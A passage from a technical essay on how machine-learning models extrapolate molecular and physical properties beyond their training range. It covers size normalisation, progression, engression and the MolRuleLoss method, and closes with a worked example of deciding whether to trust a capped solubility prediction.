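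The last method works because an alkane chain is made of repeated units. A chain of n carbons weighs 14.03n + 2.02 daltons, so its weight per carbon is 14.03 + 2.02/n. This is 14.16 at 15 carbons and 14.09 at 30, so the model barely has to extrapolate. Multiplying by 30 then accounts exactly for the chain's length. The cap still applies, but the error it causes falls from 210 daltons to 2.

*Representations of molecules and materials for interpolation of quantum-mechanical simulations* (2020) defines a property as extensive if it adds up across two systems that do not interact, p(A + B) = p(A) + p(B). A property is intensive if doubling the system leaves it unchanged, p(A + A) = p(A). Extensive properties suit models that predict a contribution for each atom and sum the contributions. Most atoms in a long polymer have the same surroundings as atoms in a short one, so if a model is trained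 on short polymers, their contributions stay within the range of the training data even when the total does not. *Machine Learning for Quantum Mechanical Properties of Atoms in Molecules* (2015) used atom-level models in this way to extrapolate to saturated polymers of increasing length.

Dividing by size fails when the property is neither proportional to size nor independent of it. The 15-carbon alkane boils at about 544 K and the 30-carbon one at about 723 K. Treating boiling point as extensive would double the first figure and predict 1,088 K for the longer chain. Per-atom features are almost the same for both chains, so a model that predicted boiling point directly from them would give the longer chain a value about 180 K too low. Size therefore has to be a feature, which puts the longer chain out of range again.

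Other properties are mixed. *Physical Pooling Functions in Graph Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) gives the example of zero-point vibrational energy, which remains at absolute zero. It grows roughly with the number of atoms, but vibrations that involve much of the molecule become slower as the molecule grows. *Machine learning of molecular properties* (2017) divides the sum of atomic contributions by the number of atoms for the energies of electron orbitals. It also tests a model that combines the sums nonlinearly, because electrons do not fill the orbitals independently.

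Physics-based features can do more than correct for size. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) modelled small-scale atmospheric processes using inputs transformed to vary less between climates. One such input is relative humidity, which stays on much the same scale in warm and cold air, even though warm air can hold far more water vapour. The models remained highly accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric simulations. These were offline tests, in which predictions did not feed back into the simulation, so they do not rule out the kind of instability that Sanford and colleagues encountered.

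### Progression

In *Progression*, Buriticá and Engelke (2024) introduced a method of the same name that learns the transformation from the data. It first replaces each value of the input x with the value at the same quantile of a Laplace distribution, a symmetric distribution with exponential tails, and does the same for the property y. Near and beyond the edge of the data, it estimates the quantiles by fitting a formula for the tails of distributions to the most extreme training values. It then fits a straight line to the transformed values near the edge, extends that line, and converts the result back to the original scale.

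Progression assumes that the typical value of y follows a nearly straight line in the tail once both variables are on the Laplace scale. The line is exactly straight if y always rises with x and there is no noise, because x and y are then always at the same quantile. Suppose y = x³ and values of x ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. Values of y a thousand times as large are then also a hundred times as rare. Progression can use these two rates to predict that y grows a thousandfold when x grows tenfold, without assuming a cubic relation.

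Buriticá and Engelke compared progression with an ordinary random forest, a local linear forest (which fits straight lines locally) and engression, which uses neural networks. They trained each on 1,000 points. The first function with several inputs was the sum of a square-root curve in one input and a cubic in the other, plus noise. They tested a shift in the inputs' mean, a larger variance and a new correlation. The random forest did worst under every change and progression did best. On a second function, with five inputs, progression and engression again beat both forests, and engression was best under both shifts of the mean.

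These functions favour methods that continue trends, because the square-root and cubic curves keep growing outside the data, where a random forest's flat prediction is bound to fail. The theory also requires continuous variables and a property without an upper limit, which excludes boron counts and the fraction of a drug that the gut absorbs. For several inputs, the method adds up one curve per input, and each curve needs enough extreme training values to estimate a tail, so the method is poorly suited to a set of 44 molecules with 1,613 correlated descriptors.

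### Engression

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) uses the noise in the training data to learn how y behaves beyond the training range. Most regression methods assume that y = g(x) + noise. Engression instead assumes that y = g(x + noise), where g always rises or always falls. If the largest training input is 2 and the noise can add as much as 2, some training values of y are values of g at inputs close to 4. The network learns the whole distribution of y for each x, because the average alone would hide this information.

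The method can therefore extrapolate only to about the largest training input plus the largest noise. In simulations with both equal to about 2, its estimates of the median were almost exact for inputs up to 4 and then drifted away from the true median. The 30-carbon chain is 4.7 standard deviations beyond the training maximum on carbon count and almost 23 on the Wiener index, so it would usually be too far out for the method.

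Shen and Meinshausen also ran tests on real data from fields such as climate science, biology and public health. Each test used one variable to predict another, with all the test inputs outside the training range. After tuning, engression's squared error was at least 30% higher than the best method's in 12% of the 590 combinations of variables and splits, compared with 34% for linear regression, 41% for an ordinary network trained on squared error and 62% for a type of random forest. Linear regression often came second, possibly because many of the real trends were close to straight lines. But each test had only one input, so none involved the correlated features that make descriptor models so hard to extrapolate.

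### MolRuleLoss

Chemists often know roughly how a property changes when one part of a molecule replaces another. Fan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models*, build this knowledge into training with a method called MolRuleLoss. They find pairs of training molecules that differ in only one substructure, calculate the average change in the property for each substitution, and keep the rules that vary little between pairs. The training loss becomes

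squared error + λ·Σ[(∂y/∂nᵢ − ∂y/∂nⱼ) − rᵢⱼ]²,

where y is the prediction, nᵢ is the number of copies of substructure i, rᵢⱼ is the known effect of having i in place of j, and λ sets the weight of the rules. The method assumes that a substitution has the same effect on new molecules as on the training molecules, apart from adjustments that the network learns for the rest of the molecule.

Its most striking result is on molecular weight. Fan and colleagues trained a graph network called GEM on molecules of 160 to 600 daltons and tested it on molecules of 600 to 700. Adding the rules reduced the RMSE from 29.507 daltons to 0.007. The error without them was slightly worse than that of always predicting the average test weight.

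This is close to the best case. The inputs were the counts of 12 elements, and the 66 rules were the exact differences in atomic mass between each pair of elements. Those differences determine all 12 masses except for a single constant added to all of them, which is easy to learn from the training data. Linear regression on the same counts could solve the problem without any rules. When Fan and colleagues added noise to the masses, the error rose almost in proportion to the noise.

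Measured properties are harder. Fan and colleagues trained melting-point models on molecules that melt below 231 °C and tested them on molecules that melt above it. The errors were about 93 and 99 °C. The lower figure presumably belongs to the model with rules, since the paper reports an improvement, but Fan and colleagues call both results catastrophically bad.

Substitution rules also cannot be used to determine how much a property changes when a molecule simply gets bigger, which is the main question for a 30-carbon chain. The rules describe only the differences between the effects of substructures, and adding the same amount to every effect leaves those differences unchanged.

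### A decision about one flagged molecule

Suppose a solubility model was trained on 1,000 molecules, none heavier than 600 daltons, and uses 1,613 descriptors capped at their training extremes. A chemist is planning an experiment that requires a log S of at least −6 and wants to know whether a new molecule of 900 daltons meets that limit. The software reports 140 descriptors outside their training ranges, compared with about three for an ordinary molecule. The model predicts a log S of −5.2 with the caps and −9.5 without them.

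If the experiment required −4, both predictions would rule the molecule out, so the chemist would not have to choose between them. With a requirement of −6, whether the molecule is ruled out depends on the caps.

The chemist then checks which descriptors are out of range. Suppose nearly all 140 grow with molecular size, and the capped vector is close to the vectors of several training molecules of about 600 daltons. The capped prediction is then roughly the solubility of a smaller, related molecule, which is a sensible starting point. If the 140 descriptors were unrelated to one another and no training molecule were near the capped vector, neither prediction would have much support, and the chemist should use neither.

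The uncapped prediction depends on 140 poorly determined slopes, so it is safer to extrapolate on size alone. Suppose log S falls by 0.5 for every extra 100 daltons among similar training molecules. Continuing this trend for another 300 daltons gives −5.2 − 1.5 = −6.7. If the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, the molecule has an 84% chance of meeting the requirement if the trend stops at 600 daltons, and a 19% chance if it continues. A chemist who thinks the trend has a 70% chance of continuing should put the overall chance at

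0.7 × 0.19 + 0.3 × 0.84 ≈ 0.39.

Whether a 39% chance of solubility is enough depends on the consequences. If making the compound costs $5,000 and a soluble one is worth $20,000, it is worth making whenever the chance exceeds 25%, so the chemist should go ahead. The chemist would have to be more than 91% sure that the trend continues to decide against making it. But if success gains $20,000 and an insoluble compound ruins a batch worth $100,000, the chance has to exceed 83%. Someone who looked only at the capped prediction would see 84% and proceed. At 39%, the chemist should refuse to rely on the model and measure the solubility of a small sample first.

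If the same chemist instead had to rank ten such molecules of different sizes and couldn't measure any of them, extrapolating on size would be the better choice, because the caps would remove most of the size differences between them. If the property were the fraction of a drug that the gut absorbs, and it had already levelled off among the largest training molecules, the capped prediction would be better because the trend would be unlikely to resume.
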